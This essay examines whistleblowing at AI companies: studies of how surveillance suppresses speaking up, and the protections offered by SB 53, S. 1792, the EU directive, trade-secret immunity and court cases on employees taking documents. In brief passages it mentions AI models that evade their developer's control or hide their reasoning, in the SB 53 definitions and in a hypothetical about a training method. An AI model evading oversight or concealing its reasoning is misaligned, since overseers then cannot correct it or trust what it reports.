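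Academic research gives some support to that suspicion. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. It found that intention to report and actual reporting correlated differently with features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing. A policy that makes employees more likely to say on a questionnaire that they would report wrongdoing may therefore do little to make them report it when they see it. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) notes that scholars had repeated this concern since 2005 but done little to test it.

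Employees also have to guess how managers will react. James Detert and Amy Edmondson found that people often hold back because of untested beliefs about risk, such as the belief that a boss will take any suggestion as criticism. These beliefs are hard to correct because employees who stay quiet don't find out whether they were right. Ruth, in the earlier example, could ask the other team why it marked the test report invalid. If she assumes that this would look like an accusation, she may not ask, even if the team would have been glad to explain.

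Managers can change such guesses somewhat. NYU Stern describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries, in which people who felt powerless withheld more information. The effect was much weaker among those who thought their supervisor was open to hearing from them.

Employees can argue openly and still be afraid to raise some concerns, so managers could easily mistake open debate for a lack of fear. Elad Sherf and colleagues, whose work Psych Safety summarises, combined earlier studies and followed employees for six months. They found that speaking up and staying silent have largely independent causes, so the same person can do a lot of both. An AI researcher may argue freely on the company's chat system about how fast the industry should move, but say nothing about one bad test result.

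### Studies of surveillance and speech

The best-known evidence that surveillance silences people is about citizens rather than employees. Jonathon Penney found that people viewed Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects less often after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much data the US National Security Agency collected. His before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the leaks from that of other changes that summer, and reading an encyclopedia differs considerably from reporting a danger.

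Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment examined speech more directly. She reminded some participants that the agency monitors citizens' online activities, then measured their willingness to give political opinions online. According to Quartz, the reminder had a strong effect on the roughly two-thirds of participants who thought the surveillance was justified. They were more willing to speak if they believed most people agreed with them, and less willing if they thought they were in the minority.

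If the same thing happens at work, monitoring will mostly silence employees whose views are unpopular, and it may affect even those who think the monitoring is reasonable. Many safety researchers at AI companies, including Aschenbrenner, do think it is reasonable. But an employee knows exactly who can fire her, which is a more specific risk than citizens usually face when they post an opinion online. She may also feel a duty to report that nobody feels about commenting online. It is hard to say whether these differences would make the effect stronger or weaker at work.

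### Monitoring at work

Research on employees usually measures stress and output. Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples covering 23,461 workers. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, and they found that monitored workers were more stressed. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples and reported these correlations:

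| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Harmful behaviour at work, such as loafing or wasting resources | 0.09 |

These effects are tiny. A correlation of 0.1 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences between workers. However, Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies underestimate the effect on satisfaction and stress in real workplaces. In one of those studies, undergraduates put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes. Even the field studies came mostly from call centres, where the work is standardised and managers monitor it to improve output. AI developers, by contrast, monitor researchers to catch leaks, and a researcher could lose her job over one mistaken alert.

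Speaking up was not among the four outcomes, but Kensbock and Stöckmann studied it in *Big brother is watching you*. They surveyed 100 employees and concluded that surveillance through technology makes people less willing to speak up with constructive suggestions. This is close to the question at an AI company, but the sample is small, and suggesting an improvement to the work is much safer than reporting that somebody hid a test result.

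Monitoring may also make people behave worse. Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees, and the monitored ones were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, and damage or steal equipment, according to IFSEC Global. The survey alone proves little, because employers may monitor workers they already distrust. So the researchers gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and told half that they would be monitored electronically. All of them had a chance to cheat, and those who expected monitoring were more likely to do so, as Mellor (2022) also reported.

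The researchers thought monitoring made people feel less responsible for their own actions, though the effect was weaker when people believed their employer treated them fairly. Thiel's study was about cheating, but the same explanation might apply to silence. An employee who knows that the company records everything could assume that whoever reads the records will notice a danger, and so not report it.

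Other experiments on monitoring have had mixed results. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored their mistakes. The monitored students were less punctual, but no more or less likely to steal, and about 10% of all participants stole. Because the monitoring was aimed at mistakes, this doesn't show that monitoring aimed at theft would fail. Some earlier studies mentioned by IFSEC Global found that monitoring deterred theft by restaurant workers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes an experiment with 768 telemarketing employees and suggests that monitoring may restrain those who would cheat while demotivating others.

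How an employer monitors people seems to matter too. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the larger study, found that workers had more positive attitudes where organisations monitored openly and less invasively. An AI developer could apply this fairly easily by telling staff what it logs and who may search the logs, although any employee planning a theft would learn this too.

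### What AI company staff say

Nobody has yet published a representative survey of staff at the leading AI developers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for employee protections, has been running a survey with Coventry University that is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The questions cover what employees know about ways to raise concerns, what would stop them from raising concerns, and how their employers evaluate the concerns they receive. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published any results.

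The results will need careful reading when they come. Participation is voluntary, so employees with a grievance may be overrepresented, and the most frightened may not respond even anonymously. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, so it may be impossible to tell how many responses came from each company. To screen out impostors without asking anyone to prove their identity, AIWI uses trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looks for inconsistent responses. These checks may catch a careless impostor but probably not a former employee.

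The other evidence is thinner. Some current and former insiders interviewed for a campaign to make AI companies publish their whistleblowing policies did not know, understand or trust their employers' internal reporting systems. Researchers whose work the University of Manchester publicised concluded that AI engineers recognise ethical risks but that workplace culture keeps them from acting, and they plan to test this in a larger survey. Tomek Korbak also claims that OpenAI's dismissals frightened his former colleagues. None of this shows how common the problem is.

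### What an AI developer can infer

No published experiment appears to have tested whether leak controls reduce safety reporting at an AI company, so AI developers have to rely on studies of other workplaces. Together, those studies suggest that monitoring alone has a small average effect on ordinary employees. They are much less reassuring about an employee who knows of a serious danger, holds an unpopular view and expects to be identified from the logs.

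Restricting employees' access may matter more than monitoring them. The table below assumes that each employee who sees a danger decides independently whether to report it. The first column of results uses the 64% reporting rate from the private-sector survey, and the second assumes that fear has cut the rate to 50%.

| Employees who see the danger | Chance that nobody reports it, at 64% | Chance that nobody reports it, at 50% |
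|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 50% |
| 2 | 13% | 25% |
| 5 | Under 1% | 3% |

With five witnesses, fear makes little practical difference because somebody will almost certainly speak up. With only one, the danger stays hidden at least a third of the time, even with no more fear than usual. Real employees don't decide independently, though. They may all fear the same manager, and in 2010 a third of federal employees said they would be influenced by a belief that somebody else had already reported the problem. Both tendencies make large groups less reliable than the table suggests, but a company that reduces the number of witnesses from five to one still loses a good deal of protection.

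Restricted access also makes it harder to report anonymously, an option that 80% of federal employees considered important. One inspector general told the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board that an anonymous reporter could include her own name in a list of people for investigators to contact, so that she would look like an ordinary witness. This works only if the list is long enough to hide her. Another inspector general advised against anonymity when only a few people know the facts, because a reporter who signs her name can later prove that managers knew who she was.

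A company that tightens its security should not take a fall in safety reports as good news. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies with more internal reports had fewer major lawsuits and smaller government fines, which suggests that frequent reporting is usually a sign of a healthy company. AIWI goes further, saying that better whistleblowing policies benefit both companies and employees. That may be true, but well-run companies might have both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

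An AI developer could get better evidence from its own staff by introducing new leak controls to teams in random order and comparing how many safety problems each team reports. A raw count would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many problems there were to find. The company could therefore plant a few fake test failures, much as security teams send staff fake phishing emails, and count how many employees report them. It would have to warn everyone in advance that it does this, and promise not to punish anyone for what they reported or failed to report. Some employees might then dismiss a real failure as a planted one.

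## What law protects an AI employee who reports a danger?

In the United States, an AI employee who is punished for reporting a danger may have no law to rely on unless the danger was also illegal, even if her company had promised not to punish people who report problems. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that there is no single federal whistleblower law. Private-sector workers rely on separate statutes for particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only people who report a breach of the law.

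This leaves a large gap at AI companies, because few laws limit how dangerous a model may be. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected her, since she would have been reporting what a model might do rather than a crime or fraud.

Federal employees are better protected, because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers them if they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Teresa Chambers, a US Park Police chief, lost her job in 2004 after telling the Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and parkways less safe. To decide whether she had reported such a danger, a federal appeals court looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. She won her job back in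 2011.

By that standard, a general warning that AI might wipe out humanity would probably be too vague. Ruth's finding is much more specific because she can name the model, the fault and the number of runs.

There is a reasonable case for protecting only reports of illegality, because a judge can look up what the law forbids, whereas people can argue endlessly about what is dangerous. An employer may also fear that every dispute over a release date will become a protected report, although the requirement that a danger be specific already excludes most of these disputes.

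### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It forbids them to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the law's safety and transparency rules. The employee needs only reasonable cause for the belief, and remains protected if it turns out to be wrong.

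A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
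- evade the control of its developer or user.

Some serious dangers fall outside this definition. If a chatbot encouraged hundreds of vulnerable people, one at a time, to harm themselves, the harm would not count because it would not come from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack would probably not count either, because it is unlikely to have done $1 billion of damage. An employee who had warned of it would have to argue that she reasonably feared something far worse.

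Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold, but the threshold doesn't apply to reports that a company broke the rules. One of those rules forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Ruth might struggle to show that the 14 test runs she found put 50 lives at risk, but she would find it easier to argue that the company misled the public by reporting none.

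The rule on misleading statements also helps people whom SB 53 does not otherwise cover. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as serious harm from a model that has escaped control. That almost certainly includes a model evaluator like Ruth, but perhaps not an engineer on another team who saw the same report, and not a contractor. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a breach of state or federal law to the government or to her managers. Because SB 53 makes it illegal to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, section 1102.5 protects the engineer if she reports that her employer has done so.

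Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", so a court might have to decide whether it includes a member of Congress. Journalists and outside safety groups are not on the list. SB 53 might protect the talks Mikita Balesni says he had with OpenAI's leaders about model designs, if he reasonably believed that such designs posed a catastrophic risk. It would not protect him for giving Ryan Greenblatt a copy of his proposal.

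Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. Each month, the developer must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. Each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to tell employees about their rights.

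An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she reports an honest hunch and her manager works out who she is, she could therefore have no protection, even though the law allowed her to use the channel.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court can order the company to pay her legal fees if she wins. She can also ask for a temporary order before the trial, for example to get her job back. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. The judge must also consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether a temporary order is fair. An early order could help an AI researcher more than damages several years later,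 when much of what she knows may be out of date. But the order does not stop the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct, which could include a breach of security rules.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers that takes effect in January 2027, appears to contain no whistleblower protections. They are less necessary there because the state's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report dangers, even when no law has been broken. Illinois has had a similar general law since January 2025, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among the states. Illinois employees therefore do not have to depend on SB 315, the state's frontier AI law.

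| Law | Who is covered | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Only if the risk is catastrophic | The attorney general, a federal authority, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | No | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
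| New York, general law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Yes | Supervisors and public bodies, usually after an attempt to tell the employer |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | Yes | Supervisors, officers, board members, government agencies |

An engineer in an AI company's New York office may therefore have broader protection than a colleague in San Francisco who reports the same danger.

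The European Union also protects people who report lawbreaking, but its laws cover more of what AI companies do. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a known danger can be a breach. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has expressly covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues who help them.

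A worker may report directly to the authorities. She may also go public if they take no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. The "Right to Warn" signatories asked AI companies for something similar in 2024.

Once Ruth shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it acted for good reasons. But the EU directive works through member states' national laws. Ruth could tell the EU authorities about a model on sale in Europe, but if her employer fired her from a job in California, she would probably have to rely on American law.

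### The federal bill

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company whom they reasonably believe can deal with the problem.

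The U.S. Senate text protects reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is any security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology "by theft or other means". Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak protection for model weights described almost exactly this kind of problem. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

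The second half of that definition would cover dangers that break no law, which is why many campaigners support the bill. According to Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, 22 groups told the Senate committee responsible for the bill in a letter that technology insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

But the wording refers to a failure to respond to a danger, not to the danger itself. An employer could therefore argue that an employee's first report of a problem is not protected, because nobody has yet failed to respond to it. A court might well reject this argument, since it would give the least protection to employees who report soonest, but Congress could settle the question by adding a few words.

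An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury trial. If she won, she would be entitled to her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs.

Under the AI whistleblower bill before Congress, an employee would have to complain to the Department of Labor before she could sue. The bill uses the complaint procedure from an aviation-safety law, which allows only 90 days to file. The six-year period described in The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies to the lawsuit, not the complaint. Unless Congress sets a longer period for complaints, an employee who relied on the six-year figure could miss the deadline and lose her claim.

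Under the bill, employers could not use a contract to take away any of these rights, and could not force an employee into private arbitration first. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the "Right to Warn" signatories, risked nearly $2 million in equity rather than sign OpenAI's exit agreement. No such agreement could stop him from going to Congress if the bill were law. But the bill does not cover statements to the press or the public, so it would not by itself void a promise never to criticise the company.

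In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if any senator objects. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties blocked a range of bills this way in their last week before the election recess. S. 1792 was still pending on 5 November.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were still arguing in early December over what else to add to that bill. If the protections do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

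### Would federal law displace the state protections?

Congress could also weaken employees' existing protection, because a federal law can preempt, or override, state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

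It is unclear whether SB 53's whistleblower section would survive the draft federal bill. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and its protections apply only to frontier developers, so a court could treat them as part of the regulation that Congress meant to replace. The general whistleblower laws look safer because they do not regulate how anyone builds a model. But section 1102.5 would become less useful at AI companies if California's ban on misleading safety statements disappeared and no federal rule replaced it. The draft bill also contains some whistleblower protections.

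Newer versions may leave more to the states. Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which contains safety rules for the most powerful models. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting that bill to preempt only state AI laws that are less strict than the bill itself. Stronger state protections for whistleblowers might then remain in force.

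President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and to consider withholding some federal funds from states that have them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so employees in California can still rely on SB 53 unless a court blocks it.

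### How a court tests a security reason

An employer accused of retaliation will rarely admit it, and may have found a genuine security violation by the employee. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report. S. 1792 would apply nearly the same test, taken from the aviation law.

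The first step is easier for employees to meet than many older tests, which required them to prove that the employer's stated reason was false. Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman, said his employer, PPG, fired him for reporting a scheme to mistint slow-selling paint. PPG said it fired him for poor performance. In 2022 California's Supreme Court held that an employee suing under section 1102.5 does not have to disprove the employer's reason. He can win even if it is true, as long as his report also contributed to the firing and the employer cannot show it would have fired him anyway.

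The US Supreme Court removed another obstacle in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), ruling unanimously that employees suing under a financial whistleblower law don't have to prove that their managers meant to punish them. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for UBS, a bank. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS fired him in 2012, during what it described as job cuts. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that he had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court held that Murray instead had to show that his complaint contributed to his dismissal.

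S. 1792 uses much the same language, so the ruling would probably apply to it too. The ruling would matter at OpenAI if the dismissals came from paranoia rather than malice, as Balesni has suggested they might have. If a manager fires someone because her safety report made him honestly suspect her of leaking, the report still contributed to the decision.

An employee still has much to prove under this test. In 2025 the appeals court again set aside the verdict for Murray, because the trial judge had let the jury find for him if his report merely "tended to affect" UBS's decision to dismiss him. The ruling left him without a final award thirteen years after his dismissal.

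At the second step, the company has to show that it would have dismissed the employee even without the report. Showing that its rules allowed the dismissal is not enough. In federal employees' cases, judges consider how strong the evidence for the dismissal was, how much reason the officials involved had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had not reported anything. Evidence about the treatment of similar employees was not public in the OpenAI and Google disputes, but in a lawsuit the employee can ask the court to make the company hand it over.

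Timing helps an employee more at the first step than at the second. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. The short interval justifies a close look at the dismissal, but it cannot show whether the discrimination complaint was justified. It would be more useful to know whether the company began investigating her before or after she raised her concerns.

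Judges also become suspicious when an employer changes its explanation for a dismissal. If the dismissal letter cites a messaging app but in court the company cites poor performance, it will have to explain the change. But a company that says little at first and adds details later has not necessarily changed its explanation.

A violation that a company discovers only after firing an employee can't have been its reason for firing her. But if the violation was serious enough to justify dismissal, it may still reduce her back pay and prevent her reinstatement under *McKennon v. Nashville Banner*, a 1995 Supreme Court decision. This gives employers an incentive to keep searching a whistleblower's records after firing her.

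### A dismissal over a messaging app

Suppose Ruth tells her manager about the missing test results on 2 March and writes to California's attorney general the same day. On 20 March a newspaper publishes details of a different model. The manager suggests that investigators look at Ruth, and they find that she has discussed work with colleagues on an unapproved messaging app, which she admits. The company fires her on 10 April for breaking its communications policy, and she sues under SB 53.

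Ruth probably passes the first step. She is a covered employee, she reported to people on the permitted list, and she had reasonable cause to think that the published document was misleading. Her manager knew about the report before giving her name to the investigators, and the company fired her less than six weeks after she made it. It doesn't matter at this step that she did use the app.

The second step may depend on the company's disciplinary records. Suppose it had caught 40 other employees using the app in the previous two years, none of whom had reported a danger. If it fired only the two who had sent model designs to outsiders and warned the other 38, it will struggle to prove that it would have fired Ruth anyway. If it fired 36 of the 40, it will probably win, even if her manager was glad to see her go.

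The result is harder to predict if the policy is new and Ruth is the first person to break it. The judge would look at what the company had told its staff, whether managers used the app themselves, and whether anyone had considered a warning. Gaps in the evidence hurt the company at this stage because it has to meet a high standard of proof, but they could have hurt Ruth earlier. If her manager had mentioned her name to the investigators in a corridor and nobody had written it down, she might not have been able to show that her report contributed at all.

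Disappearing messages could hurt Ruth as well as the company. If she left automatic deletion on after deciding to sue, the judge may penalise her for destroying evidence.

Her protection also depends on whom she was writing to. If she had used the app to contact the attorney general's office, the messages would have been part of her protected report, and SB 53 forbids a company from enforcing a policy that prevents such reports. SB 53 would not protect messages that sent the test results to a researcher at another organisation, and sending them would give the company a much stronger reason to fire her than her choice of app.

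## May a whistleblower take confidential documents as evidence?

A whistleblower may sometimes take confidential documents as evidence, but a law that protects her report does not automatically protect how she gathered evidence for it. An employer that punishes her can say it did so only because she copied files. It can also sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and prosecutors can charge her if the copying was a crime. A rule that protects her from one of these actions may not protect her from the others.

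### The trade-secret immunity

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court, but Congress also used it to protect some whistleblowers. The immunity is in section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code, printed in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. A person who discloses a trade secret is not liable under any federal or state trade-secret law, civil or criminal, if she meets three conditions:

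- she discloses it in confidence;
- she gives it to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney;
- she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

She may also include the secret in a court filing, provided that she files it under seal.

A private letter to California's attorney general would be in confidence, but a comment on an agency's public website would not. The attorney can be the employee's own. In 2018 a federal court in Pennsylvania protected a dismissed manager who had disclosed secrets to her lawyer. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* described this as the first such ruling. The violation need only be suspected, so an employee who is honestly mistaken about the law should still have immunity. The word "solely" poses a greater risk, because an employee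 who also keeps a copy for her next job or tips off an investor has a second purpose.

The list of recipients does not include journalists or safety non-profits such as METR. It also excludes European regulators, since the only officials named in the immunity are federal, state and local.

The trade-secret immunity also does not cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but lawful. Suppose an unpublished training method makes a model hide its reasoning, and no law forbids the method. An engineer in New York who describes it to a state agency may be protected from dismissal, because the state's general whistleblower law covers some dangers even when no law is broken. But she suspects no violation, so the immunity would not cover her disclosure of the method, and her employer might still be able to sue her for it.

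The immunity applies only to trade-secret law. It does not prohibit employers from firing employees, and the provision does not mention claims for breach of contract. Nor does it protect illegal acts such as accessing material without authorisation, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her under the federal act.

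It is unclear whether the immunity covers acquiring a secret as well as disclosing it. The law firm Pepper Hamilton (2019) raised the question with the example of an employee who takes files, refuses to return them and says he is immune. The text mentions only disclosure, though it would be odd if an employee could lawfully hand a document to an official but was liable for having copied it first. An employee may also have to fight a lawsuit before a judge decides whether he is immune. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the insurer Unum's case against Timothy Loftus, who had given company documents to his lawyer, because nothing yet showed what the documents contained or whether Loftus had any other use for them.

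### SEC Rule 21F-17

The anonymous OpenAI employees who complained to the SEC in 2024 relied on a different protection, Rule 21F-17. Under this rule, no person may "take any action to impede" someone from communicating with the SEC's staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, with an exception for some information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*).

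The rule does not require intent to impede, as the law firm Allen Matkins' *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC’s Whistleblower Rule?* points out. A company can therefore break it with a carelessly worded contract. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements.

For an AI employee, the rule's main limit is that it covers only possible violations of securities law. A developer that lied to investors about its safety tests might have broken that law, but one that honestly disclosed a reckless risk probably would not have. The rule also does not say whether an employee may copy documents to send to the SEC. Only the SEC can bring a case under the rule, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Expert Q&A*, so an employee can't sue under it. Some lawyers doubt that the rule is valid in its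 present form. Bishop, in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?*, calls it "outrageously broad".

### How judges weigh the taking of documents

Most of the leading cases come from discrimination law, where employees often need their employer's files to prove unequal treatment. Kathleen Niswander, who adjusted claims for the Cincinnati Insurance Company from her home, joined a class action accusing it of discriminating against women. Her lawyers asked for any documents that might help. She had none about unequal pay, so she sent papers that reminded her of times when she thought her supervisor had retaliated against her for joining the lawsuit. Some were claim files containing policyholders' personal details. Her lawyers gave the papers to the company during the lawsuit, and the company fired her in December 2005.

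In the Sixth Circuit's *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008), a federal appeals court asked whether she had acted reasonably and listed six factors:

1. how the employee obtained the documents;
2. who received them;
3. what they contained, including how badly they needed to stay confidential and how relevant they were to her claim;
4. why she handed them over, and in particular whether the other side had formally requested them;
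5. how much the employer's privacy policy covered;
6. whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Niswander lost. The judges thought only the first two factors helped her, and only slightly. She had legitimate access to the files for her work, but she had searched them for material to use against her employer. She gave them only to lawyers, but she could have given the lawyers notes of what she remembered, since the claim files proved nothing.

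The judges compared her with two earlier employees. One, O'Day, searched his supervisor's desk on the night he was refused a promotion, copied a list ranking staff for layoff and showed it to a colleague who was due to lose his job. O'Day lost his case in 1996. The other, Kempcke, found documents suggesting age discrimination on a computer that his employer, Monsanto, had issued him. He gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them, and in 1998 an appeals court let his case go ahead.

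Two of the judges in Niswander's case disagreed about the sixth factor. Judge McKeague wrote that an employee who can preserve evidence without breaking the policy must do so. Judge Gilman thought it might still be reasonable to take confidential papers to a lawyer for advice. The court left the question open. The answer could decide many AI cases, because an employer can nearly always say that the whistleblower should have taken notes, although notes are a poor substitute if somebody later deletes the original.

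New Jersey's highest court was more generous in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010). Joyce Quinlan, a senior human resources manager, sued for sex discrimination after the company promoted a man over her. She gathered more than 1,800 pages of company documents, according to a summary on JD Supra. According to the law firm Ogletree, the company did nothing at first, then fired her after learning at a deposition that she had also copied another employee's personnel record.

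The court weighed seven factors, most of them similar to the six in Niswander's case. It also asked whether the employer routinely enforced its confidentiality policy, whether the disclosure had unduly disrupted its business, and how the decision would affect the wider balance between employers' and employees' rights. It restored the jury's verdict for Quinlan by five votes to two. According to Greco, a lawyer who summarised the ruling, the company could fire her for taking the documents but not for using them in her lawsuit.

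Justice Albin, dissenting, called this a "hair-splitting distinction". The distinction is certainly hard to apply when an employer learns of both acts at once. But it makes a jury consider what the employer really objected to, and Quinlan's employer had tolerated the copying until it came across one of the documents in her lawsuit.

The ruling does not stop prosecutors from charging employees who take documents. In 2015 the same court upheld the indictment of Ivonne Saavedra, a school-board clerk who had taken hundreds of documents to support her own discrimination suit. She could argue at trial that she honestly believed she was entitled to them. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, told companies that handling such cases uniformly would make it harder for an employee to claim that a criminal complaint was retaliation.

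### Erhart and JDS Uniphase

Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, came to believe that the bank was misleading its regulators. In early 2015 he reported it to the SEC and to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main supervisor. He also emailed bank files to his private account, copied others to a USB drive, and sent his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers. He said he sent her the spreadsheet for safekeeping because he feared the bank would destroy evidence. He later sued the bank for retaliation. The New York Times reported the suit the next day, the bank's share price fell by 30%, and the bank countersued.

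In the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2017), Judge Cynthia Bashant ruled separately on each thing he had done.

| Erhart's act | Could the bank enforce its confidentiality agreement? |
|---|---|
| Giving information to the two regulators | No |
| Taking bank files | Not if a jury found it reasonably necessary to support his allegations |
| Emailing his mother and using his girlfriend's computer | Not if a jury found that he was protecting relevant files from what he reasonably saw as a risk of destruction |
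| Giving secrets to the press, which he denied | Yes, if the bank could prove that he did it |
| Describing the bank's conduct in his public lawsuit | Not if it was reasonably necessary for his claim |

Bashant thought whistleblowers often need documents to back up their claims. The SEC received more than 3,200 tips in one year through its whistleblower program alone, and documents help its staff tell which tips deserve attention. She took the words "reasonably necessary" from a 2011 appeals case, Cafasso, in which an employee had copied nearly eleven gigabytes of her employer's data after looking only at the file names. Erhart, by contrast, said he chose each document because it supported a particular allegation and had opened all of them in the course of his work.

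The bank disputed this, saying he had obtained the chief executive's personal tax returns without his manager's knowledge, according to the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020). He admitted keeping papers in a bag buried in his closet.

In 2022 a jury awarded Erhart $1.5 million and rejected all the bank's counterclaims, according to *Whistleblowing law protects reporting of possible employer misconduct*. An appeals court upheld the award in February 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *BofI Fails to Overturn $1.5 Million to Whistleblowing Auditor*, 2025). The verdict does not show that he needed every file, because a jury can reject a claim for other reasons, such as a lack of harm.

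Erhart took more than nine years to win his case. Meanwhile, the bank's chief executive sued him over the personal records and won $1,502. The trial judge then awarded the chief executive more than $1.3 million in legal fees, according to the law firm Proskauer. A California appeals court overturned the judgment in December 2023 because of errors in the jury instructions.

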